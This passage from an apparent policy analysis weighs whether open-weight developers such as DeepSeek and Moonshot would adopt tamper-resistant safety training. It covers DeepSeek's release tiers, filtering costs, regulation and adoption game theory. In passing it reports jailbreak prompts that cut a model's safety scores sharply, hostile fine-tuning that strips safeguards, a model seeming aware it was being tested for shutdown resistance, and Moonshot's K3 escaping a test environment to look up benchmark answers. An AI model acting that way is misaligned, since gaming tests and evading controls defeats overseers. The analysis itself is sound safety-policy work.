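DeepSeek went further, at least in writing, when it published a 12-page summary on 3 December 2026 of how it will decide whether to release a model. The fullest account is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself.

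In each area, DeepSeek will compare the new model with the strongest open-weight model and leading closed models, then place it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's level in that area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the standard assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the model comes to set red lines, apply safeguards, consider a phased release and get approval from an ethics committee |
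| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Show in internal records that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

A high rating in one area is enough to trigger the stricter conditions, even if the model is mediocre overall. DeepSeek will also approve its own online service and the release of the weights separately, so it may offer a model through its API without ever publishing the weights.

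*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that every model DeepSeek plans to publish must be tested in all four areas without the filters that protect its online service. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams including safety, law and product, and can invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews, the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

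DeepSeek's policy does not appear to require tamper-resistant training, but 程 describes two provisions that come close. The first is a general commitment to check where pretraining data comes from and to clean and filter it strictly, without specifying which subjects DeepSeek will remove. The second is a commitment to prioritize, for L2 models, safeguards that still work after release.

A method that survived fine-tuning would satisfy the second provision of DeepSeek's policy, but ordinary refusal training might satisfy it too, because refusals are built into the released weights and keep working unless someone removes them. DeepSeek could therefore follow its own policy without ever using a deep method.

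The tests have a similar gap. Running a model without its outer filters shows what it will do for someone who downloads it and changes nothing, but not what it could do after a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI tried to find that out with gpt-oss. Neither 程 nor 刘 mentions fine-tuning as part of DeepSeek's tests.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which appeared about a week before the policy, shows how the policy might apply in practice. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but the two organizations agreed on the fee in advance and DeepSeek had no power to change the findings. V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open-weight models in all five areas tested, which correspond to DeepSeek's four. On those results, a model like it would fall into L1, and DeepSeek could publish the weights without the committee's approval.

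Yet the DeepSeek model's safeguards were weak. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia AI's testers adapted their prompts to get past the safeguards. DeepSeek's outer filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but people who download the model do not get them. Concordia AI warns that a less capable model does not necessarily pose less risk once people are using it. It used only DeepSeek's API, so it could not test the effects of fine-tuning. The model often seemed aware of being tested, particularly in the experiments on resisting shutdown, and Concordia AI advises care with those results.

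Under both DeepSeek's L1 tier and Moonshot's cut, a model is acceptable if something at least as dangerous is already available. Özcan and colleagues criticised this standard as a moving target. It also gives developers a reason to want filtering. A DeepSeek model that would otherwise lead the open-weight field in biology could drop from L2 to L1 if filtering removed some of its knowledge of the subject, and the company would avoid an extra analysis and a committee vote. But DeepSeek would get the same benefit from a filter that an attacker could undo in an afternoon, as long as the company's own tests did not include the attack.

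The policy gives DeepSeek considerable discretion. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analysis of how far its most capable models are from the red lines. 刘 doubts that companies will keep promises of this kind when they conflict with commercial interests. But DeepSeek has committed to explaining each release in the model card, where outsiders will be able to see what it tested. For DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, Casper and colleagues found nothing on any of their five safeguards. The new policy touches on at least two of them, the choice of training data and staged release.

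### Research, rules or bad publicity

These changes support the case for funding only if published research helped cause them. A company can leave its own hacking exercises out of a training run without reading a paper. The best evidence of influence would be a citation, shared code or a method the developer names.

The gpt-oss filter fails this test because it came from OpenAI itself. Moonshot's filtering probably fails it too. According to Constantin, Moonshot attributes the decision to the risk of an open release and credits no published method. Moonshot did compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, as filtering researchers do, but any competent engineer would think to do that.

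Bad publicity is a more likely cause. In July, the British and American governments reported that K3 would attempt attacks, and in August it drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin recounts. The White House had also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. In October, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its new Kimi model, and that ability had drawn some of this attention. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also reports the announcement alongside growing fears that AI could speed up hacking. The timing suggests that publicity played a part, though Moonshot may have had other reasons.

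DeepSeek's policy has a clearer link to published work. According to ChinaTechNews, it refers to red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote. DeepSeek is using something that outside safety researchers made freely available, but it is a way of judging risk and does not require DeepSeek to change how it trains its models.

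Regulation probably also played a part. DeepSeek's four areas nearly match the four "systemic risks" that the European Union's 2025 code of practice singles out, and its minimum of seven committee members is the same as the one in China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science.

This evidence is a poor basis for assuming either the 30% adoption rate in the invented example or a rate of zero. Moonshot and DeepSeek have shown that they will accept some limits on what they publish, but neither has yet had the choice described in the funding argument, which is whether to train a large model with a proven, cheap and durable safeguard.

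### Safety techniques that did spread

Other safety techniques have a longer record. Bengio and colleagues write that closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safeguards from open models, and that improvements in closed systems "often inform open source research". The funding argument relies on transfer from closed to open developers, which they describe in weaker terms.

Preference training, the technique behind most refusals, is the best example of that transfer. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 and described the results in early 2022. By July 2023, Meta had used it to train the chat version of Llama 2, whose weights it published. Bengio and colleagues now call the technique well established and describe open-source projects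 that release data, code and training recipes for improving it. DeepSeek's policy lists reinforcement learning on human-labelled data among its ordinary safety measures.

Preference training, a safety method that closed labs funded and published, reached open-weight developers fairly quickly. But it also made models much better products. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, people preferred the answers of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers with no interest in safety would have adopted the method anyway. Filtering virology out of training data has no such commercial benefit, so the spread of preference training is weak evidence of how quickly filtering would spread.

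Several open-weight developers have also adopted guard models, which are filters published alongside a main model. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Casper and colleagues list later ones from Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and Nvidia (NemoGuard), and consider them a meaningful contribution to safety. Businesses that run public chatbots have good reason to want a guard model. The developer can also build one without changing the main model, so it need not delay a release or lower a benchmark score. Deep safety training lacks these advantages because it changes the main model.

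Closed labs' safeguards may also affect open models by accident. Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so few such answers would have been available to copy. If this conjecture is right, the protection was short-lived, since Moonshot's further training took the same base model from 33.3% to 90.5% on its hacking test.

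DeepSeek's policy follows a practice that closed labs began. Anthropic published the first company framework linking safeguards to dangerous capabilities in September 2023. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, more than double the number at the start of that year. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's is the first Chinese policy of this kind designed specifically for open weights. DeepSeek's policy came more than three years after Anthropic's, whereas preference training took about a year and a half to spread from OpenAI's language models to Llama 2. If deep safety training spread as slowly as the frameworks did, a method published next spring would not reach some major open-weight developers until 2030.

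## What adoption costs an open-weight developer and what it brings

Open-weight developers give away their main product, so they have to earn money from something else. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, Chinese developers hope to win market share with open models and then sell cloud and support services to businesses that build on them. A safeguard makes commercial sense for such a company if it brings in or protects more income than it costs. Running a filter costs little compared with the risks of adopting it, which nobody has measured well. The benefits depend heavily on what governments and testers choose to check.

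### The cost of a filter

O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter used 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model. If a developer's pretraining run cost $20 million, a hypothetical figure, a similar filter would cost about $166,000. If there were also a one in ten chance that the filter would prove wrong and the developer would have to pretrain the model again, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 million, about twelve times the cost of the filter.

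If a filter removes too much, the developer can fix the mistake without a new pretraining run by training the finished model on the missing documents, which is also how an attacker would undo the filter. Maiwald and colleagues spent less than $100 to restore almost all of the performance their protein models had lost to filtering. Removing too little is more expensive to fix, because the dangerous knowledge is then already in the weights. The developer would have to pretrain again, add a shallow patch or release the model as it is, and a company racing its competitors would probably not pretrain again.

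Nobody knows how likely such a mistake is in a very large model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote together, calls filtering one of the most durable defences available and says that it does not harm performance on unrelated tasks. It also says that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. A developer therefore can't predict from a list of removed documents what the model will be unable to do.

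Researchers have measured the loss of neighbouring knowledge only in small models, where it was slight. No one yet knows whether a drug company would notice it in a model the size of Kimi K3. Filtering out hacking knowledge could be a commercial problem. The legal site Lawfare gives three reasons why American companies turn to Chinese open-weight models: they are cheaper, they run on the customer's own hardware and they have proved capable at cybersecurity tasks. A thorough filter for hacking would remove the third reason. Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro did not remove it, but the cut also left most of the model's hacking ability in place.

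Weaker fine-tuning would do serious harm to the business of a company like Alibaba. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, and describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. A safeguard that made Qwen harder to customise could slow that loop. Data filtering should not cause this problem for most customers, since the model can still learn about anything outside the filtered subject. Methods like TAR might interfere with harmless fine-tuning on subjects related to the blocked one. Researchers have tried these methods only on small models, so the effect on a commercial developer is again conjecture.

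Two recent releases provide some evidence about delay. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, and broader access and an API followed before the weights, according to Tse and colleagues. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to Reuters. Neither company was delaying its weights to filter data, and a developer can sell API access during such a delay. Filtering would cause a delay before pretraining, when a company can prepare the data while its computers are busy with another model.

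Losing users to a rival that skips deep safety training is the least certain drawback of adopting it. CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that startups in America and Europe are moving to DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi K3, and that K3 costs half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with no knowledge of weaponised viruses would cost these startups no more to use, and few of them would notice that the knowledge was missing. A developer that filtered out hacking knowledge would have more reason to worry about losing users, because security teams would notice immediately.

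### What a developer could gain

Adoption could spare a developer some bad publicity. The American testing centre CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2026) reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all. But ordinary refusal training would have prevented that result. As long as testers mostly use models as released, a developer gets no more credit for a safeguard that lasts ten thousand fine-tuning steps than for one that lasts ten.

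A ban would be much worse than a bad report, and the developer's own government could impose one. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), the U.S. Commerce Department had taken a similar step in early June, restricting Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking abilities. It later lifted those controls.

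A company whose business depends on open release would lose far more from such a ban than from any filter. If it could show that restoring a model's dangerous skills would cost millions of dollars, it would have a strong argument for being allowed to release it. No current method lets a developer show this, least of all for hacking.

Access to foreign markets is a weaker reason to adopt deep safety training. Lawfare recounts that the day after the American controls on Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Qwen. Such customers want a model that no foreign government can take away. Deep safety training doesn't threaten that access, but a customer has little reason to pay extra for a model that strangers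 cannot turn into a weapon.

The same customer might well pay for good behaviour that survives fine-tuning. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and a bank that adapts GLM to its own documents does not want its chatbot to become more willing to help fraudsters. A developer could advertise this durability and charge for it, at least through support contracts. Unfortunately, researchers have the least to offer on this kind of deep safety training.

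Lower liability is even harder to value. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Gomes notes that under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, companies that deploy modified models can be liable for the resulting harm. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts may have to decide whether that exemption applies to weights that a company gives away to sell cloud services. Gomes also notes that liability influences commercial actors but does nothing about non-commercial misuse.

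Good standing with governments may matter more to Chinese developers than any lawsuit. Z.ai has endorsed a framework that would directly reward tamper resistance. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones, and a model qualifies for unrestricted release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for modified versions too, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. A model that someone could easily make dangerous would get a staged or restricted release. They also call for developers to test how dangerous hostile fine-tuning could make a model before publishing its weights. The framework only makes recommendations, and developers face no penalty for ignoring them.

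### European rules

The European Union's AI Act sorts general-purpose models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Gomes explains that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Open-weight models below that threshold are exempt from some of the documentation required of closed ones, but those above it get no exemption. For these models, Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including with adversarial methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

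The duty to reduce risks could cover tamper resistance, but the Act does not specify this. The voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, is more explicit. Its signatories promise safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and suited to how they release the model. The code also lists filtering training data as a possible safeguard. Özcan and colleagues add that it encourages open-model developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, because they cannot easily monitor misuse afterwards.

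This gives a signatory some reason to use deep safety training, but not a strong one. The code sets no minimum number of fine-tuning steps that a safeguard must survive. A company could argue that surviving a few hundred steps was the best anyone could do, and it would be right about methods applied after pretraining. Coverage is a bigger problem. Mistral reportedly committed to the code, but Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and the first list of signatories a few weeks later included none of the main Chinese open-weight developers. The Act still applies to those companies if they offer their models in Europe, but they can comply another way.

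The threshold does not encourage filtering. A filter barely changes the amount of computing power used in training, so the model stays in the systemic-risk class even if it can provide little information about viruses. A developer can try to rebut the presumption that its model belongs in that class, but a biology filter does not address hacking, and a regulator would want to look at both.

### Chinese rules

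China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues describe them as mostly concerned with content control, intellectual property and user rights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260 revised in September 2026, deals more directly with open release. According to Tse and colleagues, it calls on developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities of downloading a model, and specify prohibited uses. A developer could do all of this in a well-written model card without changing the model.

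The draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover technologies closer to the capabilities that deep safety training would block. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce explains a plan to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. The plan would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The ministry says such tools could help attackers get into critical infrastructure, and mentions the danger of non-state groups obtaining them.

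The treatment depends on how a company supplies its model:

| How a developer supplies a restricted AI technology abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| Installed locally for a foreign customer | Needs an export licence |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Published as open source | Automatic licence, issued almost on application |
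| Already public through open source or a paper | Outside the controls |

Publication therefore gets easier treatment than a private sale to one foreign bank, even though anyone can obtain the published version. The ministry says it wants to encourage open source. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* offers a reason: China has fewer advanced chips than America and compensates partly by releasing models that developers around the world then improve.

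The ban on malicious-code technology might still give a developer a reason to remove a model's hacking ability, since an automatic licence presumably wouldn't help with a banned export. This depends on whether officials treat a general coding model that can write malware as the banned technology, which is unclear from the ministry's explanation. The explanation also doesn't distinguish between permanent removal and removal that a buyer could reverse, so officials might accept either.

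For now, China's technology export rules mostly add paperwork. Until the final list takes effect, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) requires companies to register before they transfer or license a listed technology abroad. They must state the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. The public could comment on the proposed revisions to the list until 15 November.

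### American rules

American federal policy on new frontier models relies on a voluntary scheme in which companies give the authorities access 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finished the scheme's framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) both report that the scheme exempts open-weight models from American companies. If these reports are right, a company like Meta gets no credit under the scheme for making its open models tamper-resistant, or even for testing them.

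State law goes a little further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Both laws give developers a reason to test and document their models, but neither specifies how long a safeguard must last once other people have the weights.

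A draft Senate bill could change this. Negotiators want it to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also override state AI laws. It had not become law by early December 2026.

A duty of care could reward tamper resistance without mentioning it. American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable with a test from Judge Learned Hand. A company was careless if it skipped a precaution for which

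B < P × L

Here B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a filter costs a developer $2 million in total, and leaving it out creates a one in a thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster. P × L is then $10 million, which exceeds B, so the developer should have used the filter.

A company can be negligent for skipping a precaution even if the rest of its industry skips it too. In 1932, Learned Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but they were cheap and available. If courts treated AI in the same way, publishing a well-tested filter would raise the standard of care for every developer within their reach, which would give those developers some reason to use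 it. But a plaintiff would have to show that the filter would have prevented the harm, and then collect damages from a company that might have no assets in America.

Lawmakers could also reward developers with protection from lawsuits. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. If a safe harbour covered only models that had passed a hostile fine-tuning test, it would reward developers for making models resistant to such fine-tuning, which most of these rules don't do.

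### Developers who start from someone else's model

Everything so far concerns companies that train their own models from scratch, but most developers download a base model such as Qwen, fine-tune it and publish the result. Some of these developers later grow. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese labs initially built on Meta's open models.

A small developer cannot filter the pretraining corpus, because the base model's developer has already chosen it and usually hasn't published it. The small developer's version probably retains whatever the base model learned about dangerous subjects, such as how to culture a dangerous virus. If the base model never learned this, the small developer gets the protection without any extra work, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary customisation will not undo it.

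The most effective step for a small developer is to choose a filtered base model. The developer can also screen its own fine-tuning data, which takes little work because the dataset is small, and repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues recommend this whenever training data or methods change. A company that trains a base model further on billions of words of scientific text needs to be more careful, since it could put back what the original developer removed.

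Small developers can afford some of the methods for hardening a finished model, but these have the weakest record, and one of them, TAR, also made its test model worse at unrelated subjects. A guard model is easier to add and is useful for a developer's own customers.

European law divides the responsibility in much the same way. Tse and colleagues write that someone who modifies a model becomes its legal "provider" only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used for the original training, far more than nearly any small developer will use. So the duties stay with the company that trained the base model, which is sensible for filtering because nobody else can do it.

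Because many models are built on a few base models, small developers don't need to be persuaded one at a time to adopt deep safety training. If Alibaba filtered the training data for its next Qwen base model, thousands of later models would inherit the result, including many from people who had never heard of deep safety training. But Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used base model also reaches all the applications that depend on it, and that downstream developers may not adopt a corrected version.

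### Ways to make adoption cheaper

A funder that wants developers to adopt a method can do more than publish a paper. The options differ in which costs they reduce, and some help only one kind of developer.

A released classifier saves a large developer the work of deciding what counts as dangerous and collecting examples. But if the earlier arithmetic is roughly right, the risk of a failed pretraining run is a larger expense than building and running the filter, and a classifier alone does little to reduce it. Tested code and a full account of a model near commercial size would help more. The account would cover what the filter removed, what the model could no longer do and how long it withstood attack. If the code and account lowered the chance of a failed run from one in ten to one in fifty, they would save the developer in the example $1.6 million per run. A classifier that finds dangerous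 documents could also help someone looking for them, so its publisher might prefer to share it only with established developers.

Filtered datasets mostly help universities and medium-sized companies that train on public text. Moonshot and DeepSeek prepare their own data and regard it as a competitive advantage, so they would probably not replace it with someone else's.

A safe base model would help small developers most, if it were good enough for them to want it. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that America should make safer open-weight models a national priority or cede the global ecosystem to China. A government could pay for a filtered base model as part of such a programme. But the model would have to compete with Qwen on quality, and do so again when the next Qwen came out. A one-off grant would not be enough, because developers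 would abandon the model within a year.

Subsidies could instead go directly to developers, for example as computing time for companies that filter their training data. In theory this would suit Moonshot or Z.ai, but the US government seems unlikely to fund Moonshot, which it accuses of using banned chips. The Chinese government or a philanthropic funder would be more plausible. A closed lab could also pay, though it would be funding a competitor's training run.

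A shared fine-tuning test is probably the best value. An institute such as CAISI or AISI could attack every major open-weight model with the same budget and publish how much it cost to restore the blocked abilities. The results would help distinguish good safeguards from bad ones, providing a basis for blame, liability and government approval. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that common evaluations can make safeguards seem more durable than they are. The test would also need to change regularly, because a developer that knew the exact attack could prepare for that attack specifically.

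Purchasing rules would give developers a financial reason to pass the test, since a government department or a bank could refuse to buy services built on models that failed it. The rules would affect the cloud and support services from which open-weight developers hope to earn their income, but not customers who download the weights and pay the developer nothing. Hosting sites could partly fill that gap by displaying test results next to the download button. Tse and colleagues see these sites as one of the main remaining places to apply controls after release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

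### When each developer waits for the other

A developer's best choice may depend on what its rival does. Consider two similar open-weight developers, A and B, and these invented amounts:

- Adopting the safeguard costs $2 million.
- If only one adopts, it loses $4 million of business to the other but gains $2 million worth of government goodwill. The holdout gains the $4 million of business and loses $3 million through bad publicity and closed markets.
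- If both adopt, no business moves, and each gains $5 million because governments leave open release alone.

The table shows each developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with the situation in which neither adopts.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | A +3, B +3 | A −4, B +1 |
| A does not adopt | A +1, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

A does best by doing what it expects B to do. If B adopts, A gains 3 by adopting and 1 by holding out. If B holds out, A loses 4 by adopting and nothing by holding out. The same is true for B. Both outcomes, where both adopt or both hold out, are stable, so the developers can get stuck holding out even though each would prefer that both adopt. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

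A does not need to be certain about B. If p is the probability that B adopts, A expects 3p − 4(1 − p) from adopting and p from holding out. Adopting is better when

3p − 4(1 − p) > p

which means that p must be above two thirds. A subsidy of s million dollars for adopting lowers the required probability to (4 − s)/6. With $1 million, A needs only an even chance that B will adopt. With anything above $4 million, A should adopt whatever B does.

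A funder could get the same result for less by promising the money only to a developer that adopts alone. If both developers believed a promise of slightly more than $4 million, both would adopt, and the funder would pay nothing. The promise would be harder to keep in practice, because a developer could exaggerate how much business it had lost.

If a mandate fined developers more than $4 million for holding out, adoption would be the better choice whatever the rival did. In this game, imposing the fine on one of the two developers would be enough to get both to adopt. If a European or Californian rule forced A to adopt, B would see this and prefer to adopt too.

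That last result depends on the $3 million that a lone holdout loses through bad publicity and closed markets. Without that loss, the holdout would gain $4 million instead of $1 million, which is more than the $3 million it would get by adopting. Each developer would then hold out whatever the other did, and a mandate on A alone would transfer business to B. Paying each developer more than $1 million to adopt would restore the assurance game, but each would still have to trust the other to adopt. Because a holdout's losses matter this much, reports like CAISI's may encourage adoption more than they are meant to, provided the testers look for safeguards that last.

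Open weights at least let developers test each other's models. Moonshot can't inspect DeepSeek's training data, but it can download DeepSeek's model, fine-tune it and see how quickly the dangerous knowledge comes back. It can do this only after DeepSeek releases the model, and by then Moonshot has probably finished its own pretraining. But it can use the result for its next model, and these companies release models often enough for that to matter.

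## How much danger is removed, and for how long, if only some developers adopt

Someone who wants help with a weapon can compare open-weight models such as Kimi and Qwen as easily as a rival developer can, and download whichever capable model has the weakest safeguard. How much danger a safeguard removes therefore depends partly on the models released by developers who don't use it.

### The lowest stretch of wall

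The economist Jack Hirshleifer described weakest-link goods in 1983, using an imaginary island that floods in storms. Each family owns a slice of the coast and builds its own stretch of sea wall. The water comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so a family whose wall is already higher than its neighbour's gains nothing by adding to it. If x₁ to xₙ are the heights of the n stretches, the island's protection is

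min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A determined attacker's costs work the same way. Let C₁ to Cₙ be the circumvention costs of all the open-weight models good enough for a particular attack. An attacker who shops around pays

min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

If removing the safeguard on Moonshot's model costs $1 million and removing the one on an equally capable DeepSeek model costs $100, an attacker will choose the DeepSeek model and pay $100. The attacker can still pay $100 if Moonshot raises its figure to $10 million.

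The list of models includes old ones, because nobody can recall published weights. A filter in the next Kimi can prevent only the dangerous abilities that the new model would have added, since Kimi K3.1 Pro will still be available.

Filtering of training data is already uneven among specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2, which models genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the developers of ESM3-open, which models proteins, left out many viral proteins. But ESM-2, one of the most widely used protein models, was trained on a public database that includes viral proteins, and anyone can download it. Someone who wants predictions about a virus doesn't need to get around the filtering in ESM3-open if ESM-2 is good enough.

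Hirshleifer found that free riding is a milder problem for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods. If each family on an island maintains part of the sea wall, a family that skimps on its part can't rely on the neighbours to make up the difference, and gets flooded with everyone else. But this result depends on each contributor wanting the protection. An open-weight developer that bears little of the harm has less reason to contribute, like a landowner who lives on the mainland.

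Universal adoption also becomes harder to achieve as the number of developers grows. Suppose six developers have models good enough for some attack, and each independently has a 90% chance of adopting the safeguard. The chance that all six adopt is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 26%. Real decisions would not be independent, since a mandate or a rival's example can influence several developers at once, but the calculation shows why 90% adoption might leave a determined attacker with plenty of options.

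### Adoption by the leaders buys a delay

Partial adoption helps because the holdout's model is usually worse than the leader's. On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Suppose that every open model better than Ergo had a perfect safeguard and Ergo had none. Attackers would then have to use Ergo, which was 84 days further behind than Kimi. If Amazon kept pace with the closed labs, each new capability would still reach attackers, but about 84 days later than if nobody had adopted.

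Partial adoption delays attackers by however long the best non-adopter's model lags behind the one they would otherwise have used. The delay disappears if the non-adopter catches up.

If only Moonshot adopted, the delay would be much shorter than 84 days. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash among the models that Kimi had just overtaken on a general index. There might be no delay at all for hacking, since DeepSeek's model scored higher than the released Kimi on Moonshot's own test.

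The average four-month lag since January 2026 amounts to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An attacker held back by 84 days would lose a noticeable amount of capability, but less than a full generation of models.

The value of this delay depends on what defenders can do with the time. Twelve extra weeks could be very useful against hacking, because software companies can fix flaws quickly. They would do much less against a new virus, because developing a vaccine and giving it to enough people takes far longer. Data filtering works best for biology and worst for hacking, so deep safety training is most likely to produce a delay where a short one helps least.

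### Harms that fall with each adopter

The weakest-link analogy assumes someone who searches for the worst model. Much of the harm from AI probably involves no such search.

For misusers who use whatever model an app gives them, each developer that adopts deep safety training removes some danger, roughly in proportion to how many people use its models. For example, a teenager who asks a homework app how to make a poison is using a model the app's company chose, and is unlikely to download another. If that model never learned the answer, the safeguard works regardless of what other developers do.

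However, people who lack the skill to modify a model can still switch by downloading one that somebody else has modified. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fewer people may stay with the most readily available model than one would expect, especially for misuse that has an online community around it.

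The weakest-link model also fits accidents badly. A hospital that fine-tunes Qwen on its own records is not trying to make the model dangerous, and it gains nothing from another developer's less safe model. If the safeguard survives the hospital's fine-tuning, one fewer risky system is in use.

The evidence that filtering survives innocent fine-tuning is more mixed than O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia suggested. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered protein model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, as a drug company might well do. Its predictions about viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved, so it stayed ahead, but fine-tuning unrelated to viruses had still restored some of what the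 filter removed. Protein models may be unusual here, because the fine-tuning taught them the task on which they were then tested.

The case for partial adoption is strongest for durable dispositions. Few people would deliberately choose a model that lies to them or resists being shut down. If half of all AI agents ran on models whose honesty survived fine-tuning, there would be fewer harmful lies than if none did. Each model would provide its benefit separately, so Moonshot's work would still help even if DeepSeek did nothing.

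Disasters that a single system could cause are an exception. If one model could copy itself across the internet and do lasting damage, the risk would depend more on the worst-behaved capable model than on the average one. Even then, each adopter would reduce the risk somewhat, because fewer badly behaved models would mean fewer chances of such a disaster.

The invented funding example can now take switching into account. It assumed that at 30% adoption the method delivers 30% of its full $500 million benefit, or $150 million. Suppose instead that attackers who would switch models cause 80% of the expected harm. For the remaining 20%, the benefit still rises in step with adoption:

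$500 million × 20% × 30% = $30 million

For the attackers who switch, assume that the adopters include all the leading models and that the best non-adopter is 84 days behind. If the harm would otherwise be spread evenly over three years (1,095 days), postponing it by 84 days removes about 8% of it from that period:

$500 million × 80% × 84/1,095 ≈ $31 million

The total is about $61 million, well under half the original figure and only a little more than the research's $50 million cost. If a close rival held out and there was no delay, the benefit would be $30 million, less than the research costs. These numbers are as hypothetical as the earlier ones, but they illustrate how much the benefit depends on who the attackers are and which developers hold out.

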